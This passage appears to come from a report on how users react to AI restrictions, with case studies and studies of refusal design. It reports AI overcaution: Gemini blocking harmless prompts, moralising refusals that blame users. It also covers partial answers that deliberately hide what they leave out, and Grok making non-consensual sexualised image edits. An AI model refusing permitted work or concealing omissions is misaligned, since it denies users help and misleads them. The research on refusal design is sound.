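Some former players built a rival, NovelAI, which launched in June 2021 with encrypted stories and no such filter. It ran on open models far smaller than GPT-3, so its first customers probably accepted worse writing in exchange for privacy and fewer limits. There is no reliable count of how many people moved. Later that year, the protest led Latitude to stop moderating unpublished stories, though the company still tried to prevent the model from writing sexual content about children.

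Stability AI restricted Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator it released in November 2022, by filtering the training data. It excluded images that a classifier had given a probability above 0.1 of being unsafe. This removed pornography but also a great many ordinary pictures of people, and users complained that the model drew people badly. They also complained that it no longer imitated famous artists well. Many blamed the filter for this too, but the main cause was that the company had replaced the component that interprets prompts.

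Stability AI released version 2.1 on 7 December, 13 days after version 2.0. It had trained the model further with a filter threshold of 0.98, so an image that scored 0.5 now passed. The company said the first filter had been too conservative.

Stable Diffusion users could run the model on their own computers, so nobody could take the older version 1.5 away from them. That makes reactance a weaker explanation for their protest than lost functionality, because they could still make whatever they had made before. It also meant that Stability AI's new model had to compete with its free predecessor.

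### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI offers chatbots that play characters, such as video-game heroes and celebrities. On 29 October 2025 it announced that by 25 November it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the decision to growing pressure from lawmakers and a series of lawsuits. Nolan's *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (2025) reports that the suits accused the company of endangering children.

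Jones reports in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that teenagers protested the ban, but it stayed. Their protest put little commercial pressure on Character.AI, because a threat to leave works only if the company wants to keep the customer, and Character.AI had already decided to stop offering these users its main product.

With the ban, Character.AI risked losing a limited share of its audience. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that the company has roughly 20 million monthly users, about 10% of them (some 2 million) under 18. Karandeep Anand, the chief executive, said this share had already been falling.

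It is unclear what happened to usage afterwards. Jones cites 184 million website visits a month, but that figure dates from the week the ban began, so it is only a baseline. Dataconomy (2025) reports a noticeable decline in under-18 users, but this followed earlier safeguards, such as limits on romantic dialogue and reminders of time spent on the platform.

Even the earlier decline is hard to interpret. According to Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, users typed in their own date of birth and could easily give a false one. A fall in the number of registered teenagers could mean that they left or started claiming to be adults. Reactance theory would predict some false birthdays, since lying about their age would directly restore teenagers' access to the forbidden conversations.

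Character.AI offered teenagers a substitute called Stories, in which they pick characters and genres and then make choices as a structured plot unfolds. This fits Schumpe and Leander's advice to give people another means to the same goal, but it only helps teenagers who came for the fiction and does little for those who wanted someone to talk to. Safety advocates were also unconvinced, according to YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens*.

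### Claude's age limit

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024) had required users to be at least 18 since at least February 2024. In September 2026, a thread on the technology forum Hacker News announced that Claude was "no longer available for minors", and The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026) also presents the rule as new. The company had changed only how strictly it enforced the rule.

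Anthropic had tightened enforcement in stages. In December 2025, according to Gizmodo, it announced that it would flag users it suspected of being under 18 and deactivate their accounts. In April 2026 it said that some users would have to upload an identity document and a selfie through a company called Persona. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, dated 18 May, describes another route for people whose accounts the company has disabled. They can verify their age through Yoti, an age-checking company, by taking a selfie for an age estimate, photographing an identity document or using Yoti's app.

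Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that new laws in some US states require app stores to verify users' ages and share the information with developers. Claude's mobile app then turns away anyone the store has identified as under 18. Anthropic chose the limit of 18 itself, on the grounds that chatbots pose a greater risk to younger users. OpenAI, by contrast, admits teenagers to its stricter version of ChatGPT. Anthropic allows other organisations to build products for minors on its models if they add safeguards.

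Much of the recorded protest came from adults, whom the rule permits to use Claude but who objected to proving their age. One Hacker News commenter wrote, "If they make me ID for it I'll simply cancel", and planned to use an open model instead. He also wrote that he barely used his subscription anymore, so Anthropic may have been about to lose him anyway. In *Identity verification on Claude*, a thread from June, a commenter outside the United States thought the checks were enough to make him stop using Claude altogether, but he was also angry that American export restrictions had cut him off from Fable 5.

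These users were defending their anonymity, a freedom that the age limit threatened only as a side effect. Another commenter feared that Anthropic would learn his full name and address. With Yoti's check, Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail. But Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* reports that Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to collect images of identity documents in unspecified "certain circumstances". Some users also distrusted Persona because a fund co-founded by Peter Thiel is one of its investors, although Persona said that Thiel had no role in its operations.

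An adult wrongly flagged as a child has a more practical complaint. In *Help with age verification*, on a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, Seamus (2026) describes being locked out of Claude for this reason. Age checks that require lining up a face with a camera are usually designed for sighted users and can be harder for blind people. The discussion was under way by 9 May, and on 22 November Seamus reported managing to download the Yoti app and finding it accessible.

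Anthropic kept both the age limit and the checks. There is no public count of adults who left over the checks or of minors who lost access.

### Gemini's filters and its falling rating

Around 26 August 2026, Google released an update to its Gemini app that, according to users, made its safety filters much stricter. The release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) describes complaints on Google's support forum about blocked fiction, especially scenes that mentioned blood or injury. When one user asked how to convert a document to Markdown, a simple text format, Gemini treated the question as a security risk. In an undated App Store review, another user blamed the filters for Gemini's failure to explain mitosis for school.

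The AI Downside, a blog about the faults of AI products, reports that the app's Play Store rating fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars after the update. It credits these figures to MWM, a company that tracks apps.

The 3.86 is probably an average of recent reviews, because the app's all-time average could not have fallen that far so quickly. Gemini had around 30 million ratings by spring 2026. Even if every new rating were one star, it would take about 8.4 million of them to pull the all-time average down from 4.66 to 3.86. Tech Dev Notes, another tracker, counted about 638,000 new ratings in a week in May, and at that pace 8.4 million would take 13 weeks. The blog published its article less than two weeks after the update. An average of recent reviews better reflects current users' mood but also fluctuates more.

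MWM had recorded an almost identical fall in June, from 3.66 to 2.87 stars, after a different update. Reviewers complained about malfunctions that time, and one user said Gemini had invented a list of cars for sale. If MWM measured both falls in the same way, the rating dropped by 0.79 stars in June for reasons other than stricter filters, then recovered by nearly two stars before dropping again in August.

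Several other changes could have contributed to the August fall. Israel Hayom (2026) reported on 6 August, almost three weeks before the update, that users were complaining about elementary errors, forgotten context and tighter usage quotas, as well as stricter safety systems. Google also launched a new model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, that month (Google, *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026*, 2026). A low rating given because Gemini forgot earlier prompts is not a reaction to a safety restriction. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to read the reviews from before and after the update and count how many mention refusals.

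The filters also seem to have missed some content they were meant to block. On 9 August, a user reported on Google's developer forum that in 26 tests the filters blocked harmless character descriptions but let through explicit anime-style images. One person's tests are weak evidence of how often this happens, but users who see such examples have less reason to believe that a refusal protects anybody.

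Some developers using Google's AI Studio, where they can adjust the safety settings, reported that answers disappeared partway through even at "Block none". Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* describes a similar problem with an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, which seemed to ignore the settings and disrupted apps for survivors of sexual violence. Like ChatGPT's safety routing, this overrode a choice the provider had offered, so it may have provoked more reactance than a strict default would.

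Google has given no known explanation for the August change and has announced no reversal. In July, when a Google executive asked users what Gemini still did badly, the company promised many fixes but kept its restrictions on imitating celebrities, according to Android Authority's *Google asked what Gemini still gets wrong, and users didn't hold back* (2026).

A post published on 25 August, a day before the update, gives a hint of what Google was worried about. In *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Aquino (2026) warned app developers about the rise of AI-generated intimate images of people who had not consented to them. In the same post, Google (2026) asked developers to let its reviewers test every AI feature and to document the safety prompts they had tried. However, this advice concerned other companies' apps and does not explain why Gemini would block a story about a nosebleed.

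### Grok and the backlash against loose limits

The strongest backlash of early 2026 came from people who wanted more restrictions. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also replies to posts on the social network X. From late December 2025, users asked it to edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok often did this and posted the results publicly, and some of the pictures showed children.

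On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. The British government objected that this merely turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Reporters still obtained some sexualised images from Grok afterwards.

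Musk accused critics of looking for an excuse for censorship, which resembles the language of reactance, though it came from the provider rather than from users. Users who had enjoyed making the pictures lost that ability, but any protest from them had to compete with pressure from governments that could fine the company or block its product.

Many of the women in the photographs had never used Grok and had no subscription to cancel, so xAI had little commercial reason to protect them until governments made the harm expensive for the company.

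### A tentative pattern

| Case | Who objected | Could they switch easily? | Outside pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dungeon: filter on private stories | Players | Yes, but to weaker models | OpenAI, its supplier | Checks on private stories ended, core ban stayed |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0: filtered training data | Users | Yes, to the previous version | No legal order | Filter relaxed within two weeks |
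| Character.AI: no open-ended chat for minors | Teenagers | Yes, to other chatbots | Lawsuits and lawmakers | Ban stayed |
| Claude: checks on an existing age limit | Mostly adults | Yes | State laws on app stores | Limit and checks stayed |
| Gemini: stricter filters | Writers and developers | Yes | Unclear | No known reversal |
| Grok: few limits on editing photographs | People in the pictures and governments | No, many were not users | Regulators and national blocks | Limits tightened |

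Users could go elsewhere in all five cases where they objected to a restriction, so ease of switching does not account for why providers kept some restrictions and loosened others. Outside pressure fits the results somewhat better. Providers kept or added limits when courts, lawmakers or regulators were pressing them to protect children or people who were not their customers. AI Dungeon fits only partly, because its developer, Latitude, made concessions to users even though its supplier had demanded action.

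In both early cases, the provider could remove many false positives without giving up its main aim. Latitude still opposed sexual content about children, and Stability AI still filtered out most pornography. An age limit leaves less room for such a compromise, although a provider can make the check quicker or less intrusive.

Six well-known cases cannot establish the pattern. The two reversals are the oldest cases and involved small companies, at a time when regulators paid little attention to chatbots and image generators. Any of these differences might explain the results. Gemini could provide a modest test. If Google follows the earlier examples, it will stop blocking questions about Markdown but keep its limits on explicit images.

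## Ways of wording and designing refusals that reduce reactance

A provider that keeps a restriction can still choose the reply users get when they run into it. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, the most detailed test of the options, Mingqian Zheng and colleagues compared five ways of replying to the same questions.

### Five replies to the same question

Zheng and colleagues recruited 480 people in the United States. Each participant asked two questions to each of four chatbots, which covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. The questions sounded harmless, for example "What's the best way to recover deleted messages from a phone?" Before asking, participants read a motive and imagined it was theirs. For the question about deleted messages, the innocent motive was to help a relative recover family photos and messages, and the malicious one was to expose someone's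 private conversations.

GPT-4o wrote all the replies in advance. Each participant saw four full answers and four refusals, one of each type, and rated every reply on scales from 1 to 7, which gave 3,840 evaluations. The replies in the table are invented examples. The scores are averages calculated from the study's regression results.

| Type of reply | Illustration | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency |
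|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Step-by-step instructions for restoring the messages | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.35 |
| Partial compliance | "Recovery usually depends on the type of phone and whether a backup exists." | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.41 |
| Explanation | "I can't help with that, because it could expose someone's private messages." | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.25 |
| Redirection | "I can't explain that, but I can suggest ways to back up a phone." | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.58 |
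| Direct refusal | "I can't answer that." | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.72 |

A direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points compared with a full answer, while partial compliance lowered it by 1.41. The negative effects of partial compliance on helpfulness, frustration and willingness to use the chatbot again were also less than half as large. Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction by only about 0.8 points compared with refusing flatly.

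The motive that participants imagined mattered much less than the type of reply. Average satisfaction with a direct refusal was about 1.7 among participants who imagined an innocent motive and 2.4 among those who imagined a malicious one. For partial compliance, it was about 4.1 in both groups. These averages come from adding together the coefficients in Zheng and colleagues' regression, and they contradict the paper's claim that people with a malicious motive reacted worse to refusals. The regression behind that claim includes the motive, the type of reply and whether the chatbot treated the motive correctly. The first two determine the third, so the regression can't separate their effects.

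The participants were only playing a role, and Zheng and colleagues could not check how well they kept to it. Someone who really wanted to read another person's messages would notice at once that a vague reply was useless, but someone only imagining that wish loses nothing when the reply is vague.

The study also did not measure reactance. Participants gave a single rating of frustration, which covered feeling blocked from a goal, disappointed with the response's usefulness or annoyed at not getting what they had requested. The rating therefore mixes something close to a perceived threat to freedom with the loss of a useful answer.

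Zheng and colleagues then tested whether AI models reply in the way people prefer. They gave nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, 45 questions of their own and 440 others that looked more harmful. The models' replies changed when the user's motive was given, but when the models did not answer in full, they seldom used partial compliance.

Training methods may explain this. Six reward models, which score replies during training, often ranked partial compliance below every other type of refusal. Several ranked direct refusals highest when the user's motive was malicious. A model trained on such scores would learn to refuse in the way people like least. All these systems date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

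### Politeness

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared a brief denial that gave no reason with factual, opinionated and diverting denials. In one study the chatbot lacked the ability to help, and in the other a policy restricted it. People found the brief denial more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style, but when Zheng and colleagues tested redirection a year later, it did no better than explanation.

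Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, did measure reactance. They asked 158 people to tell a chatbot about a plan that went against good advice, such as eating fast food despite high blood pressure. The chatbot then tried to change their minds in one of three styles:

- The direct chatbot gave orders, such as "You should not use a hosepipe."
- The polite chatbot made suggestions, with phrases such as "you might consider".
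- The third chatbot used "verbal leakage", in which it let a criticism slip, hesitated and corrected itself.

On a scale from 1 to 7, perceived threat to freedom averaged 2.75 with the direct chatbot and 2.00 with the polite one, and anger averaged 2.45 and 1.73. These differences are about 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations, nearly twice the effect of forceful wording in the health studies. The polite chatbot was also more persuasive. But even the direct chatbot's averages were well below the middle of the scale, so it did not make the typical participant very angry.

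Verbal leakage, in which the chatbot let a criticism slip and then corrected it, threatened people's freedom as much as direct orders did, with an average of 2.83. The correction did not undo the criticism's effect, so a refusal that calls a question dangerous and then softens its tone might also fail. Participants also found the polite chatbot dull, which is a drawback in a health coach but hardly matters in a refusal.

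The chatbot in this experiment gave advice rather than refusing requests, so participants were still free to eat the burger. Cox and colleagues mention a more relevant earlier study, in which people refused a friend's request. Words such as "may" and "could" made the refusal seem more polite but did not necessarily stop the friend from asking again. Polite wording might therefore make chatbot users less angry without reducing how often they reword a refused request.

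### Refusals that sound like accusations

Linguists describe a refusal as a threat to "face", the image of ourselves that we want others to accept. People usually soften the threat when they turn down a friend by apologising, hesitating or giving an excuse, such as being busy, which puts the blame on themselves or their circumstances.

AI models do much less of this. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and used another model, GPT-5.5, to classify the replies. The models declined 77% of the requests.

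| Reason the model gave | Share of refusals | Where the reason puts the blame |
|---|---|---|
| The request is harmful, illegal or wrong | 70% | On the user |
| None | 23% | Nowhere in particular |
| The provider's rules forbid it | 6% | On the provider |
| The model lacks the ability | 1% | On the model |

Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. Models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%.

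Blaming the user may be fair when someone asks for help with a violent crime, but it is unfair when the model has mistaken a harmless question for a harmful one. Li and colleagues used only harmful requests, so their figures do not measure how often models wrongly blame users.

Expressions of concern can also sound like accusations. When a user asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused and encouraged anyone having thoughts of harming others to see a mental health professional. A crime novelist who received that reply might feel accused of having such thoughts. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, around 40% of refusals described the request as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude.

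An apology does not prevent reactance if a judgement follows it. In *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, Zappavigna (2025) analysed the language of chatbot refusals and found that they tended to moralise even when they opened with an apology.

The moral tone could help explain why ethical refusals did worse than technical ones in Pasch's data. But Li and colleagues studied only the models' words, not how users reacted to them.

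Blaming the provider's rules spares the user an accusation but reminds her that a company has decided what she can ask, and reactance begins with that perception. A better explanation might be that the system cannot tell why someone is asking. This is often true, and it allows the chatbot to add that most people who ask have a good reason. No experiment described here has compared the three explanations.

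### Offering a choice

Another way to reduce reactance is to remind people of the freedom they still have. Cox and colleagues describe experiments by Carpenter and Pascual on the phrase "but you are free", added after a direct request. People found these requests less threatening than either plain or polite ones, and they complied more often.

The phrase "you are free to decide" works in a request because it is true. Someone asked for a donation by a stranger can say no. When a chatbot refuses a user's request, she has lost the freedom to get the answer, and the phrase does not restore it. It might even sound sarcastic. Cox and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people can become reactant when they notice a hidden motive and feel manipulated.

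A refusal can still offer real choices. The woman whose mother has ovarian cancer can still decide which hospital to ask for a second opinion, and a chatbot that won't estimate her mother's chances could let her choose between an explanation of the treatments and a list of questions for the doctor. This resembles the skin-protection experiment, in which people who could choose between sunscreen and clothing felt less reactance. The evidence comes from advice and requests, so the effect could be smaller in a refusal.

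The wording also should not make a fixed limit sound negotiable. People resist a limit more when they think it may still change, so "I'd rather not give a dose" could provoke more attempts than "I don't give doses, whatever the reason".

### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI published a training method in August 2025 that encourages models to give as much help as they safely can. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that the company had previously trained models either to answer a request or refuse it. The decision depended too much on the request's wording. One user asked for the technical details of a circuit that ignites a fireworks material, and OpenAI's o3 model supplied them. When the same request began with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", o3 refused.

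Safe-completion training judges the reply instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a safe partial answer and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. It then practises on many prompts while two reward models score its replies. The total reward is

*r = h × s*

where *h* is how helpful the reply is and *s* is how well it follows the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A reply can earn a high *h* by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives and being open about why it is refusing.

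Suppose a detailed but dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. General information with safe advice might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training therefore steers the model toward the general information. If a user says outright that he wants to blow up a building, the policy still requires a refusal.

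OpenAI trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was safer when a request could be either harmless or harmful, and about as safe otherwise. Human reviewers also compared the two versions' replies to prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion replies as safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other in 30%.

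GPT-5, which OpenAI trained in this way, beat o3 on helpfulness by 56% to 32%, though the two models differ in many other respects. GPT-5's mistakes were also less serious. Among its unsafe replies to prompts about biological risks, 14.7% posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

OpenAI also used an AI model to rate helpfulness from 1 to 4. These scores are harder to interpret because a flat refusal gets 1 by definition, while a reply that adds general safety advice gets 2, whether or not the user wanted the advice. That may account for much of the improvement of more than one point on malicious prompts. The human reviewers' ratings are a better guide, but the reviewers were judging replies to other people's requests. OpenAI did not measure whether users who received a partial answer felt less restricted.

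Later work also adds help to refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that steers models towards giving explanations and constructive alternatives while still refusing. In Li and colleagues' sample of models, 39% of refusals already included some substitute help, such as safer information, and 55% offered to help with something else.

### Partial answers that hide what they leave out

The partial compliance that people liked in Zheng and colleagues' study was deceptive. The researchers told GPT-4o to make these replies look cooperative but keep them vague, without stating that it was refusing. Participants still rated them the most transparent of the four types of refusal, slightly ahead of refusals that gave a reason.

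A user who does not know that an answer is incomplete may stop looking for the rest. Suppose the woman asks whether her mother can safely take two medicines together, and the chatbot replies only that combinations vary and doctors consider many factors. She may conclude that there is no particular danger. The provider also risks angering users who find out, as the reaction to Fable 5's hidden limit suggests.

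A partial answer can be open about what it omits. GPT-5's reply to the fireworks request begins by saying that it can't give detailed instructions and names the details it is leaving out. It then lists safety standards to follow and offers to draft a checklist of questions for a supplier. For the question about deleted messages, the two versions might look like this:

- **Hidden:** "Recovery usually depends on the type of phone and whether a backup exists."
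- **Open:** "Recovery usually depends on the type of phone and whether a backup exists. I'm leaving out specific recovery tools, because people also use them to read other people's messages."

Neither Zheng and colleagues nor OpenAI compared two such versions. Redirection, which makes the refusal explicit, scored an average of 1.33 points lower on satisfaction than hidden partial compliance, but honesty probably accounts for only part of this gap, because redirection also gave people different and often less relevant information. OpenAI's results are more encouraging because its training rewards openness about refusing, and reviewers still preferred the resulting replies to those of a model trained simply to refuse.

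Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups the same partial answer, adding a sentence about what is missing for only the first group, and asking both whether they felt that the chatbot had limited their choices. Reactance theory predicts that the extra sentence would increase the perceived threat, since people cannot react to a limit they don't notice. The researchers could then tell the second group what the chatbot had withheld and ask again. If the second group is now angrier than the first, hiding the omission saves the provider trouble only until users find out.

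### Reasons

Evidence from real restrictions comes from Reddit, where moderators remove posts that break a community's rules and sometimes explain why. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) linked these explanations to users' later behavior in a sample of 32 million posts, and concluded that educating users works better than punishing them. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) cites earlier research showing that explanations make users less likely to break the rules again.

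In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 users a few hours after a moderator had removed one of their posts. They found that 18% accepted the removal as appropriate, 37% did not understand the reason and 29% expressed some frustration. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal fair and to post again. A later study of about 10,000 Reddit users, summarised by the UF Warrington College of Business, found that users committed fewer violations after a removal, especially when they received an explanation.

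These findings are mostly correlations, and moderators may try harder to explain when a user seems willing to learn. Reddit moderators also explain removals so that users stop posting whatever broke the rule, but when a chatbot wrongly refuses a health question, an explanation that teaches the user to stop asking health questions does harm.

Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, analysed 11.8 million Reddit moderation messages from 2021 to 2025 and found that longer messages were followed by more rule-breaking. This association was nearly five times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for account problems. Messages containing causal reasoning were followed by less rule-breaking overall. The researchers suggest that a long justification makes the intervention seem more serious and so provokes reactance, though they inferred this from users' behaviour rather than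 asking them how they felt.

Chatbot Arena users, by contrast, preferred longer refusals, perhaps because the longer ones offered help as well as justification. A sensible compromise is to give the reason in one sentence and use the rest of the reply for the help that can be offered.

Zhou and colleagues also found that users were more likely to keep posting within the rules after a message from an automated account than after one from a human moderator. The difference was 4.5 percentage points when compared with individual moderators and 7.8 when compared with accounts that moderators share. Automated accounts handled easier cases, since more than half of their messages concerned account problems, compared with about one in six from individual moderators. But the difference remained when the researchers compared violations of the same type. They think an automated message feels less like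 a personal judgement. If they are right, a chatbot loses this advantage when it talks like a person and condemns the request.

Reasons also don't help everyone equally. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, people with a strong desire for definite answers gave lower overall ratings to systems that refused. Whether the system cited too little information or conflicting information made no difference, perhaps because both reasons left the question unanswered.

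### Advance notice and appeals

People's expectations affect how they take a refusal. *Beyond the Single Turn* draws on interviews with 16 chatbot users and mental health professionals to trace the experience of refusal from people's prior expectations to what they did afterwards. Someone who learns at the start that a chatbot won't act as a therapist can look for support elsewhere before confiding in it. A general warning in the terms of service would not help her, because she needs to read the notice before she starts to rely on the chatbot.

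The accompanying survey also suggests that providers should not rely only on experts to judge their refusals. The professionals rated refusals as somewhat more helpful than users did, although only 13 of the 32 users had been refused when seeking support.

Letting users appeal a refusal could reduce reactance by giving them some influence over the decision. Zhou and colleagues cite research showing that people feel more in control when they can give feedback to an automated moderator. They suggest that users withdrew most after messages from shared moderator accounts because appealing seemed impossible.

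An appeal against a chatbot's refusal has to be fast. A human reviewer's reply three days later is useless to someone who needs to know tonight whether her mother's symptoms are an emergency. A button that sends her request to a slower but more accurate filter would help her more. The appeal also has to be easy to find, since most of the refused conversations in Kireyev's logs ended at the refusal.

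Letting users appeal a refusal may encourage them to fight the limit, because it shows them that the limit can change. But if appeals sometimes succeed, some of the effort users now put into rewording requests and tricking the model would go into a process the provider controls. Appeals would also give engineers the examples of false positives they need.

Verified access goes further, since it gives back the lost option, though mainly to professionals who are willing to go through an identity check.

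### One refusal rewritten four ways

Suppose the woman is now caring for her mother at home and asks a chatbot, "How much of my mother's morphine would be too much?" The provider has decided not to give a figure because it could help someone harm themselves or another person. A poor refusal would be "I can't help with that. Providing information about overdoses is harmful and unethical." Each version in the table changes one thing from the version before it, so a provider could test the changes separately.

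| Version | What the chatbot replies | Evidence for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove the accusation | "I can't say how much morphine would be dangerous." | Indirect. Polite wording reduced anger and freedom threat when a chatbot gave advice, but Cox and colleagues did not test refusals. |
| 2. Add a short reason | Version 1, then: "Most people ask this to keep someone safe, but I can't tell who is asking." | Direct for giving a reason, which reduced frustration in Zheng and colleagues' study. Nobody there tested this particular reason. |
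| 3. Add safe information | Version 2, then: "Signs of an overdose include extreme sleepiness, slow breathing and very small pupils. If you see them, call emergency services immediately." | Direct for partial answers that hide the omission. Indirect for open ones like this, from OpenAI's comparisons. |
| 4. Offer a real choice | Version 3, then: "I can help you set up a record of her doses or write questions for her nurse. Which would be more useful?" | Indirect. Choice reduced reactance to health advice, but the experiment did not involve refusals. |
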